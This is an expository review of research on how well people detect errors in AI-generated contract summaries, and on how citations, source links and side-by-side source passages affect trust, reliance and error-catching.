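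### What language models can offer

A company that writes its own summary table can choose which terms to leave out, but a language model can summarise any contract for anyone who asks. Arbel and Becher (2023), in *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, call such tools "smart readers". In their tests, the tools shortened contracts by 66.9% and saved 14 minutes and 41 seconds of reading, without "considerably compromising the essential information". But they also found that the tools sometimes misstated legal terms or misled the reader, and so couldn't replace a lawyer. Another version of their abstract, in Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, gives the reduction as 49%.

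A reduction in length doesn't show what a summary has lost, so Arbel and Becher relied on their own reading to find out. The details here come from an automatically generated summary of *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* on Arbel's website (Arbel, 2024), so they deserve some caution. According to that summary, Arbel and Becher listed 11 "traps" for unwary customers in Spotify's terms and looked for them in simplified versions by ChatGPT and Claude. Both models conveyed most of the traps, but they differed in what they left out. Arbel and Becher also had GPT-4 simplify individual clauses from several companies and compared the results with the originals.

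Some of the problems they found would matter to a customer:

- The simplified *Wall Street Journal* arbitration clause omitted the customer's right to complain to state or federal agencies.
- Netflix's terms made payments non-refundable only as far as the law allows. The simplified version dropped that qualification, so a customer with a legal right to a refund might not ask for one.
- The simplified Amazon clause stated that goods belong to the buyer once the carrier has them. This was true, but it didn't make clear that the buyer bears the loss if the delivery fails.

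The Netflix error is an overgeneralisation of the kind that Peters and Chin-Yee counted in summaries of science papers. The summary of the Amazon clause is harder to classify. Checking it against the contract would reveal no false statement, but the reader may still miss the practical consequence.

The same account also suggests that the abstract overstates how readable the results were. The abstract describes texts that a fifth-grader (a child of about 10 or 11) could read, but on average the models lowered the reading level by only about one and a half grades, and some made the contracts harder to read. Only the best model, an early version of Claude, came close to a fifth-grade level.

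These models were from 2023 or earlier, and some of their errors arose because they had to process long contracts in pieces. Current models can take in a whole contract at once, so they may well make fewer such errors. A larger weakness is that the evidence rests on the judgement of two scholars, who checked for a set list of traps in only one contract and didn't test whether customers understood the results. Arbel and Becher reasonably point out that for most everyday purchases customers would otherwise read nothing, so even a flawed summary may help. This argument is weaker for a lease or an insurance policy, which some customers would otherwise have read or taken to an adviser.

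In *LLM-based Lossless Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension*, Google researchers tested readers on simplified texts instead of summaries. They used a model to rewrite passages in plainer language while trying to keep all the information. People who read the simplified versions scored only 3.5% higher on legal texts, compared with 14.6% higher on medical research. The overall benefit was about the same whether or not they could look back at the text while answering.

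### TermSight: a short summary for every clause

In *TermSight*, Huang, August and Sundaram (2026) designed a reading tool that keeps the contract on the screen. They first watched 20 people spend 15 minutes with the terms of service of a large site such as Reddit, Amazon or Netflix. Seventeen mostly skimmed. The participants wanted to know different things: 11 mentioned data collection, 8 intellectual property, 7 purchases and returns, and 3 arbitration and liability. Half said that what mattered to them depended on their values and how they would use the service. A single short summary is therefore likely to omit something that some readers care about.

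Three participants opened a policy that had a summary at the top, and all three later noticed that the summary left out important details. One found that the company could close an account for no reason, which the summary hadn't mentioned. Three people is a small sample, but they noticed the omissions because they went on to read the policy, which most customers wouldn't do.

TermSight divides each contract into chunks of about 250 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o then splits each chunk into snippets, each on one topic, and summarises each in a sentence of at most 12 words. The summaries appear on the left of the screen and the contract on the right. Clicking a summary scrolls the contract to the matching snippet, and a coloured bar beside the snippet leads back to the summary. GPT-4o also colours each summary red if the clause favours the company, green if it favours the user and yellow if it is neutral.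 Brighter colours mark clauses relevant to a written description of the user. Readers can also open definitions of difficult phrases and hypothetical scenarios that illustrate them.

The snippets don't overlap and together make up the whole document, which gives some protection against omission. A model that condenses a contract into one page can leave out arbitration, but TermSight should produce a sentence for every part of the text. A sentence can still leave out details. For example, "Renews each year unless you cancel before the deadline" would fit the limit but omit the 60 days. The colours could also cause a reader to miss a clause, because a pale summary is easy to skip. Several participants went to the bright red ones first, though six also skimmed the paler ones to make sure they hadn't missed anything.

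Huang and colleagues checked samples of the output by hand. Of 116 snippets, 5 had an imperfect colour, usually because GPT-4o had assessed the snippet without the rest of the contract. For example, it marked a clause that made some purchases "final and binding" as favouring the company, although another policy allowed returns if an item didn't match its description. None of the 5 errors made a clause that favoured the company look neutral or favourable to the user, which would have been more dangerous. Of 113 definitions, 4 were too general, and of 113 scenarios, 1 was false. The false scenario described a risk that users would lose ownership of content they upload, but the contract stated that they don't gain ownership of content they download.

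These rates are low, but a long contract can still contain many errors. TermSight divided the social media site's terms into 759 snippets, so the same rate of imperfect colours would give about 33 in that contract. Finding one false scenario among 113 is also compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. The published figures don't include an error rate for the 12-word summaries, the feature participants used most.

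### Easier to read, but no better understood

In the main study, 20 new participants each read two sets of terms for ten minutes, one with TermSight and one without. The terms came from Reddit and the clothing marketplace Poshmark, with the names changed, and each set contained 14 or 15 separate policies. The version without TermSight had the same layout, with a table of contents in place of the summaries. The order varied, as did which set people read with TermSight.

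Participants much preferred TermSight. Nineteen of the 20 chose it over the plain version, and it improved all seven ratings of the reading experience. These included how much people felt they had understood and how confident they were that they had found all the relevant information. Their scores didn't improve:

| Measure | With TermSight | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 6 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
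| Correct facts recalled | 1.54 | 1.30 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 20 people, the study could have missed a modest effect, and the scores are compatible with a true gain or loss of half a question. Huang and colleagues wrote the questions so that people had to read the original text to answer them fully, so the scores measure whether TermSight led people to the right clauses and helped them understand them, not whether they learned what was in the summaries.

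Finding the right clauses was hard even with the colours. TermSight marked 172 of the 759 social media snippets as relevant to the user, but people needed only 6 of them to answer the questions. Ten minutes wasn't long enough to study all 172. Huang and colleagues suggest that the summaries may also have distracted people from the contract, or that people spent their time comparing the two.

Nineteen participants clicked on at least one summary to see the original text, and the average was 17 clicks. Eleven clicked on at least one heading in the plain version's table of contents. The summaries led people to the original contract, at least when researchers were paying them to read it, whereas the summary table in the phone contract seems to have kept some people from reading further.

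Six participants described testing the tool before relying on it. One began by reading the full text and then the summaries, decided the summaries were good, and "trusted it enough for the rest of the time". This is sensible if the early clauses are representative, but the beginning of a contract may be easier to summarise than the exceptions near the end. Another, who had worked with AI, read the privacy policy first and treated the summaries as a guide rather than a guarantee.

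The study gives some evidence of misplaced confidence, because people felt they understood more but their scores didn't improve. It can't show that they trusted the summaries too much, because the plain version had no summaries to compare with TermSight's, and nobody had to accept or reject a summary or decide whether to sign. The false scenario could have been an accidental test, but no participant opened it. The colours, links, definitions and summaries were also tested together, so any one of them could have made people feel better informed.

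### Would people accept a wrong summary?

None of these experiments put deliberate errors into contract summaries and counted how many people accepted them. The Behavioural Insights Team's summaries were accurate, and Arbel and Becher didn't test readers. Gosciak and colleagues' experiment with benefits caseworkers comes closer, because the researchers knew which of the chatbot's suggestions were wrong, but it concerned single answers about food assistance, not a contract that participants had to sign.

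In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give some people a correct summary of the service contract, others a summary that wrongly states a 30-day notice period, and others one that leaves out the arbitration clause. Participants would then sign the contract, refuse it or open it, with some of their own payment at stake. Comparing the groups would show how well people distinguish a correct summary from one with the wrong notice period, and from one with the missing clause.

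*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke et al., 2024) reports three experiments in which 288 people judged legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. In the third experiment, they could tell the two kinds of advice apart better than chance, so the preference doesn't seem to arise simply because the texts are indistinguishable. The experiments didn't compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show whether participants were mistaken to prefer the model's.

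### Signing on a false account of the terms

A contract usually still binds a customer who signed it because of a wrong summary. American law starts from a "duty to read", which makes people responsible for reading and understanding a contract before they sign it. A contract can also limit the force of any simpler text that comes with it. Reddit's terms, for example, specify that the section headings are for reference only and play no part in interpreting the terms.

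The law makes exceptions for fraud. If a salesperson lies about an important term, the customer may be able to escape the contract or claim compensation even though the written terms were accurate. But many people don't know this. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, gave people stories in which a seller lied about a product or service and the customer signed, without reading, a contract that contradicted the lie. Ordinary respondents, unlike those with legal training, tended to think the customer had consented and a court would enforce the contract as written. The fine print also made people less inclined to take legal action, complain or warn others. Telling them about the laws against deception persuaded them that the seller had acted illegally, but didn't fully remove the effect of the fine print.

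Schwarcz and colleagues cite a related experiment by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan about a $200 "processing fee" for parking violations. People were less inclined to consider legal action when the fee was in a standard contract than when the company listed it separately on its website. Many people seem to think that signing a document settles the matter, however they came to sign it.

These studies involved human sellers and standard contracts, not AI summaries, and the legal position may depend on who supplied the summary. If a company puts a false summary of its terms on its own sign-up page, the customer may have a claim much like those in the fraud stories. If the false summary came from a chatbot the customer pasted the contract into, the company made no false statement. American courts generally don't release people from a contract because of a third party's mistake that the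 other side didn't know about and had no reason to know about. The customer who cancelled 45 days before the end of the service contract would then probably still owe the $600.

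## Citations and source links

The customer who owed the extra $600 could have avoided it by reading one clause of the contract. A citation should make that easy. It is a marker or link that names the source of a claim without showing its text, such as a "[4]" after the statement that the notice period is 30 days. To catch the error, the customer has to open the link, find the sentence about notice and compare its 60 days with the summary's 30. But the marker may also make the summary more convincing to customers who never open the link.

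### Trust in answers with citations

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on whether source links affect trust in AI answers. In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults read Google's AI answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the average of these ratings was the trust score. One group saw the answers without links, and another saw them with clickable links to sources.

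Links raised trust slightly, by 0.09 points, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect is probably real, because when Li and Aral repeatedly reshuffled participants between groups at random by computer, a gap this large appeared only 3% of the time.

Bad links raised trust about as much as good ones. For seven of the answers, Li and Aral made a second version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in these versions was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they changed only one link per answer, so a participant who tried a different one might have found nothing wrong. The result is also compatible with a drop of about 0.05, or half of what the links had added. Li and Aral did not need to alter the other two answers because Google's versions were already faulty. Its answer about fighting inflation included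 measures for fighting deflation and cited an article about deflation.

People shown links spent an average of about six seconds longer per answer, with most of the extra time going to the first few. A bad link in the first answer, where they looked longest, made no clear difference to trust. But that test was so imprecise that it could have missed a drop twice as large as the gain from links.

Another group saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result not written by AI. Their trust was 0.04 points higher, and Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search. However, a gap of this size appeared by chance 27% of the time in the reshuffling test. The AI label more clearly reduced people's willingness to share the answer with a friend, by 0.14 points.

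Li and Aral also tried highlighting. They coloured claims orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, and in some answers they also coloured well-supported claims green. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points below answers with both colours, so orange-only answers probably account for most of the drop. Li and Aral write that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence it shows is high or low, but no participant saw an answer with only green. A warning about disputed claims ought to lower trust in those claims. Participants rated whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether they became warier of just the orange claims or of the whole answer.

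In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked their own questions in March 2024. ChatGPT-4 answered each question in at most three sentences, and the answer appeared with zero, one or five citations. The citations came from a web search on the finished answer, so the model hadn't used them to write it. For some participants, the researchers replaced these with citations from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10.

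Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence for this is weak. Relevant citations added 0.39 points, and random ones scored 0.27 lower than relevant ones, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. Ding and colleagues don't report a test of that gain, and the standard errors suggest it could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that people's trust was lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

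Participants could check a citation by hovering over it to see the web address, and they did this for 9.8% of the answers with citations. When they checked a random citation, trust averaged 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. Answers with checked citations also got lower ratings in general.

This pattern doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because Ding and colleagues assigned the citations at random but let participants choose when to check them. A person who doubts an answer is more likely to check its source and to give it a low rating, so doubt alone could explain the pattern. Ding and colleagues had predicted it for this reason, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Seeing an irrelevant address may also have lowered trust. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to choose at random which citations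 participants must check. People who had checked a random citation didn't become measurably less trusting of later answers.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Neither experiment shows whether citations lead people to accept more wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults in August 2024. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Before answering, they saw a response from a fictitious AI called Theta. Its answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations. The links led to real, relevant pages that were generally accurate.

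| Theta's response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination was negative without links because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. The differences between rows are more informative. Adding links to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer, although people were warier of the few explanations that contradicted themselves.

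A summary is more like the responses with explanations than the bare answers, because it surrounds each claim with supporting detail. Adding links to the responses with explanations improved discrimination by about 8 points, half the improvement from adding them to bare answers. People still agreed with 77% of the wrong answers.

When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links also raised participants' ratings of how well it had justified the answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, yet participants agreed with the answer less often. Kim and colleagues might have concluded from the ratings alone that links make people more gullible.

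Stated trust and reliance can diverge like this because the presence of links can impress anyone, including the majority who never open one, while agreement also depends on the minority who open a link and discover that the answer is wrong. Confidence is also hard to interpret. When Theta was wrong, participants' confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.9 to 5.4 if it gave links, but those who had used a link to correct Theta had good reason to feel confident.

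However, Kim and colleagues used only good links. None of these three experiments measured how often people accept a wrong answer when the citation doesn't support it, and that combination may be the most dangerous for someone reading a summary.

### How often people open a source

People rarely open cited sources in ordinary use. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary placed above the search results. Participants clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to these pages. This may be a slight undercount, because the researchers counted only the first three links and collected the overviews in April, when some may have changed. The low rate isn't evidence of carelessness,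 since someone looking up an actor's age has little reason to check the source.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, without mentioning the references. The students hovered over and clicked references most often in ChatGPT, at rates of about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but they opened few sources even though they had been asked to judge accuracy.

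| Setting | How often people looked |
|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI Overview, March 2025 | 1% clicked |
| Own questions to a chatbot, March 2024 | 10% hovered |
| Students judging answers, best of nine systems, 2025 | 22% hovered, 12% clicked |
| Online participants answering hard questions, August 2024 | 26% clicked |
| 16 people thinking aloud while using ChatGPT | 64% clicked |

The last two rows come from Kim and colleagues, who ran a small study with observers before their main experiment. The rates measure slightly different things, but people seem to check more when they have a reason to, or when someone is watching. A customer with $600 at stake might check at any rate in this range. The averages also hide large differences between people. In the main experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time Theta offered them.

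### Where the sources appear

Designers might get people to look at sources more often by moving them. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four layouts with 372 participants, who used a chatbot to research and write a short essay on a policy question. All four layouts had markers in the text and offered a card for each source with its title, website and a snippet. The table gives averages per participant.

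| Layout | Where the cards appear | Hovers over cards | Times a source was open for reading | Seconds reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Hover card | Over the marker, on hovering | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Footer | Below the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Aligned sidebar | Beside the matching marker | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 |

People hovered over visible cards far more often, but the cards didn't lead them to open more sources. They opened the fewest sources with the hover card, perhaps because they learned enough from the preview. They opened the most with the collapsible list, though they often had to click just to find out what a source was. The chatbot gave each participant about 26 citations, so even with the collapsible list, people opened a source only about once for every six citations.

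The layouts made no significant difference to trust, confidence or how transparent the chatbot seemed. He and Liu also had a language model grade the essays for critical thinking. The sidebar group scored worse than the collapsible-list group when the chatbot gave few citations and better when it gave many. Based on the published coefficients, the two groups would score the same at very roughly 18 citations. But the number of citations depended on each participant's conversation, so people who saw many may have differed in other ways from people who saw few.

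This study provides little evidence about catching errors, because it didn't test whether participants noticed false claims. Participants also had to cite at least four sources, which gave them a reason to use the cards that a customer with a contract wouldn't have. A customer who wants to confirm one number might find a card that shows the right sentence more useful than any link, and designers can show such passages without requiring a hover.

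### Whether the source supports the claim

Opening a cited source doesn't help much if the source doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with citations and used another model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who opened a link and glanced at the page would usually have been reassured, often wrongly.

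When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine information from too many pages.

The method may exaggerate the problem. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to support. They also counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which accuracy was higher, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites another on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Newer models may do better,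 but these figures vary too much to provide a dependable rate.

A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through research systems in which several AI programs pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports arose in the program that assembles the report. About 31% of those errors were claims that the program's notes didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing or incomplete citation for something the notes did support.

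This makes a failed citation hard to interpret. Suppose a set of summaries makes 100 claims, 5 of them wrong, and the citations fail to support the 5 wrong claims and 40% of the 95 right ones. A reader who opened every citation would find 43 unsupported claims, 38 of them right. Rejecting all 43 would be serious underreliance, so the reader would have to look elsewhere in the document to find the 5 wrong ones.

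Summaries of a single document should have fewer of these problems. Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 0.9% of the sentences in one system's single-document summaries, and in 14.9% for another system, which ran on a smaller model. When AI-Q summarised all the pages from a search together, the figure was 62%. The 0.9% is one mistake in 110 sentences, so the true rate could be several times higher. Hirsch and colleagues used a model to find the mistakes, and its verdicts matched people's on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

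Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, for which they asked six chatbots about same-day news in February 2026. Failure to find the right source caused more than 70% of the errors, and chatbots that found it almost always extracted the right answer. A customer who pastes in a contract has already supplied the right source, so a citation helps them only if it points to the right clause. These studies didn't test whether models can point to the right place within a long document.

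There is some reason to doubt that a model used the document it cites, at least for small models. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studied what makes Llama 3.1 8B add a citation. The researchers gave the model the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs to see which parts changed whether it added a citation. The model relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, so it could cite a document that it hadn't used to produce the answer.

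This needn't matter to a reader if the document supports the claim anyway. But a model that cites by matching words might cite the wrong clause in a contract where "notice" appears in a dozen of them. Van Dort and Heuss used short documents and questions about single facts, and larger models may cite differently.

### The chance of catching an error

A citation exposes an error only if the reader completes every step:

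chance of catching the error = chance of opening the source × chance that the passage reveals the error × chance that the reader notices it

Suppose 12% of readers open the source, as with ChatGPT in Ouyang and Narechania's study. Assume also that the passage they open reveals the error 80% of the time, and that when it does, readers notice the error 70% of the time. The 80% and 70% are assumptions. The chance of catching the error is then 0.12 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 7%. At the 1% click rate for Google's AI Overviews, the chance would be about 0.6%. Even if everyone opened the source, it would be only 56%.

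The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the assumed values are too optimistic for links to whole web pages. When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of participants who opened a link answered correctly, compared with 24.2% of those who had links but opened none. If the two groups were otherwise alike, opening a link corrected about 17% of the people who would have been wrong, not 56%. With 12% of readers opening the source, the chance of catching an error would be about 2%. This is a rough estimate, because people who chose to open links may already have been more careful or more doubtful. A link that goes directly to the right clause should also work better than one to a long web page.

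Even so, opening a single citation can be worth the time. Participants who opened a link spent about one minute longer on the question, which costs about 70 cents for someone who values an hour at $40. Suppose only 2% of summaries misstate the notice period, and opening the citation exposes the error 17% of the time. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.17 × $600, or about $2. Opening that citation is therefore worthwhile even at an error rate where spending half an hour reading the whole contract wasn't. A customer who won't read the contract can open the citations for the few terms that would be most expensive to get wrong.

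Designers have to weigh this benefit against the risk that the marker falsely reassures other readers. A citation that helps 7% of readers catch an error still does more harm than good if it persuades more than 7% to accept a wrong summary they would otherwise have rejected. Kim and colleagues found that agreement with wrong answers fell overall when the links were good, so the benefit outweighed the harm. Nobody has shown that this holds when the links are bad.

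These estimates apply only to errors that readers can catch by checking the cited clause, such as the wrong notice period. A citation for the invented email reminder can lead only to a clause that doesn't mention one, and readers have no citation to open for the arbitration clause because the summary left it out.

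## Source passages shown beside the summary

Most people never open a citation, and those who do still have to find the right sentence. An interface can spare them both steps by showing each claim next to the cited passage, the source text that is supposed to support it. If a summary wrongly says that the notice period is 30 days, a customer would see the clause that requires 60 beside it. In experiments, cited passages have helped people catch errors that they could find by comparing two pieces of text. But highlights did harm in one experiment where errors could lie outside the highlighted text. And when a summary leaves out a clause, it has no claim to link to that clause.

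### How phrase-level links work

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) built an interface for patients who want to read their doctors' notes. GPT-4 summarised each note, split the summary into the smallest possible claims, and matched each claim to a passage in the note. The summary and the note appear side by side, with the claims in pale blue. Pointing at a claim turns both it and its passage a deeper blue. One note recorded a "SEM at apex radiating to axilla", which few patients could decipher, and the interface linked this phrase to the summary's mention of an abnormal heart sound.

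The same links can expose errors. One summary stated that the doctor had requested additional tests to monitor blood pressure. The linked passage read "Hypertension: Stable, continue current" and mentioned no tests. A claim with no basis in the note may have no linked passage, so it stays unhighlighted. This is a weaker warning because the reader has to notice that the blue highlighting is missing.

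GPT-4 adds the links to source passages after it has written the summary, so they don't show which text it used. Readers can still use them to find errors, such as a summary that gives 30 days where the linked clause requires 60.

Doctors reviewed 159 links in ten documents and judged 129 completely correct. Another 18 were slightly off, such as one from "sore throat and cough" to rhinopharyngitis, an illness that doesn't always cause both. The other 12 were wrong. Most of these were attached to errors in the summary, so some may have led to text that refuted the claim. Others led to only part of the relevant text, such as one sentence out of two. A partial link could be costly in an insurance policy. In Schwarcz and colleagues' study, for example, a link that highlighted only the "earth movement" exclusion would have left out the later line that restores cover for fire.

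Checking a whole summary this way is slow. The doctors took 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct a typical 150-word summary against a 300-word note, far longer than it takes to read the note. They were more thorough than a patient would be, and some of that time went to proposing fixes. Still, links seem better suited to checking a few important claims than to checking everything.

### Patients who had a reason to compare

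Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the interface with 21 people, one of whom didn't finish. Most came from a patient and family advisory council, and their median age was 60. Each answered eight questions about medical notes, half with the links and half without. For four of the questions, the summary contained a real GPT-4 error that contradicted the note or went beyond it. For the other four, doctors had verified the summary. Each question had five options, any number of which could be right, so a guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

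When the summary was wrong, participants answered correctly 12.5% of the time without links (5 of 40 answers) and 70% of the time with them (28 of 40). When the summary was right, the figures were 75% and 90%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Across all the questions, participants took an average of 2.5 minutes without links and 1.4 minutes with them, so the better results with links didn't come from spending more time.

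The score of 12.5% is striking because the notes were short enough to read in a couple of minutes. Having the document available helped little by itself, probably in part because the notes used medical shorthand. A contract is easier to read than a doctor's note but much longer, so the customer would have more trouble finding the right clause.

The links made people more accurate but hardly changed their confidence. People felt about as sure of their answers when they were right one time in eight as when they were right 70% of the time, so the links didn't give them a better sense of when they were right.

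Caution is needed mainly because the researchers' questions gave participants a reason to compare the two texts, and ordinary readers get no such questions. The researchers wrote the questions about faulty summaries so that participants could answer only by noticing and resolving the disagreement. For the service contract, this would be like asking the customer how many days' notice they must give, with the contract open beside the summary.

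Ordinary readers also encounter fewer errors. When doctors reviewed 34 GPT-4 summaries of medical notes, they found fabrications in three and claims that went beyond the note in three, so at most six had either problem. Someone who checks a dozen claims and finds nothing wrong may reasonably stop checking.

The study therefore measured whether the passage reveals an error and whether the reader notices it. It provides much less evidence about how many people would look at the passage in the first place. The best clue comes from the last five to ten minutes of each session, when participants read one of their own medical notes however they liked. Three followed every link, and two used links in both directions, largely to check the summary. Others used the links to navigate the note or understand its jargon. A researcher watched all of them over a video call.

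### Passages, whole documents and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared source passages with two alternatives, using answers that an AI had extracted from documents. Their 162 American participants checked 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One article reported that feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a large grouse, had cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The false version of this finding was that feeding had raised breeding success by 35%.

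A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that a search program found shared the most words with the answer, and the rest saw a language model's explanation of the answer. Irons and colleagues published overall accuracy and acceptance, and the acceptance rates in the table follow from those averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Seconds per correct judgement |
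|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 65 points | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 39 points | 25.4 |

People with passages could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as people with the whole article, and they took 28% less time. They were also somewhat warier of every answer, so they accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong. Passages would mainly save time for a customer who would otherwise have read the contract. The gain could be much larger for someone who wouldn't have read it, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no group that saw only the answers.

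The explanations did much worse. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, but it sometimes gave reasons against a false one. Participants who saw the explanations rated their trust in the AI's answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the full article and 4.3 for the passages. Yet neither overall accuracy, at 86%, 83% and 81%, nor confidence differed significantly between the groups. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%.

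The passages came from a simple word search, whereas an AI arguing for an answer might pick passages to persuade. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which a participant had mostly ignored the supporting information, and replaced anyone who had done this for two or more articles, so the results describe only people who looked at that information.

Participants found it harder to judge answers that combined several pieces of information, such as a list of threats to an animal. These are the answers most like a summary. Participants judged them most accurately with the full article. They were less accurate with passages, but the difference wasn't significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Still, three paragraphs can easily leave out part of what a broad claim depends on.

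### Highlights that make wrong answers convincing

Highlights can show that an answer uses the right facts even when its conclusion is wrong. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the key facts in a question and its answer, using the same colour for each fact in both places. 63 students then each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with at most two minutes per answer. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers as plain text.

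With highlights, students correctly judged 84.48% of the right answers, compared with 78.82% without. But highlights lowered the share of wrong answers they judged correctly from 72.21% to 54.83%, which means they accepted 45% of wrong answers instead of 28%. The gap between how often they accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones fell from 51 points to 39. They also decided about 25% faster. Given how widely scores varied between students, the gain on right answers could easily be chance, but the loss on wrong ones is probably real.

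Nguyen and colleagues reply that models are usually right, and estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy over a whole dataset if more than about 75% of the answers were right. But accepting a wrong answer can be far worse than rejecting a right one. Suppose the same percentages held for summaries of the service contract, and 90 summaries in 100 were right. Highlights would lead customers to accept about 5 more right summaries, saving $20 of reading each time, and about 1.7 more wrong ones, at $600 each. The highlights would save about $100 and cost about $1,040. They would break even only if about 99% of the summaries were right.

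The medical summaries and the arithmetic answers probably contained different kinds of error. A claim in a medical summary could contradict its source passage. But a model that gets an arithmetic problem wrong may still have copied every number correctly, so the highlights link matching facts without marking the faulty step between them. The same can happen in a contract summary. Suppose the service contract ends on 31 January and requires 60 days' notice, so the last day to cancel is 2 December. A summary could link the end date and the notice period to the right clauses but give the deadline as 12 December. Every highlighted fact would be correct, but a customer who relied on that deadline could cancel too late.

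Marking the source can also raise trust while making an answer seem harder to check. In Do and colleagues' study of the half-wrong answer about Beyoncé's films, numbered source sentences raised trust in the AI system from 2.63 to 3.40 out of 7, and highlighted passages raised it to 3.23. Both displays lowered participants' ratings of how easy the answer was to check, from 4.29 to 3.81. The source was a single paragraph that participants could already see, so the marks saved them little searching, and some found them distracting. Marks would probably help more in a long contract, where finding the relevant clause takes most of the effort.

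Do and colleagues also tested factuality scores, which rate how well each word or phrase of an answer agrees with the source. The ease rating rose to 4.88 when the display coloured only the low-scoring words, which marked likely errors. Factuality scores raised trust on average. The 87 people who had doubted the plain answer trusted the system more after seeing the scores, but the 17 who had thought it fairly accurate trusted it less. A designer would hope for the second group's reaction. However, the researchers wrote the scores by hand to make them correct, whereas a real scoring program would miss some errors and flag some true claims.

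### Passages for and against a claim

A single linked passage may support a claim that another part of the source contradicts. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for both supporting and contradicting passages. When a reader clicks on a sentence in an AI answer about research, the tool splits the sentence into claims. For each claim, it lists excerpts from all the papers cited in the answer, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sorts these excerpts into supporting and contradicting. The reader can open an excerpt in its paper and, if the excerpt cites other studies, can often open passages from those too.

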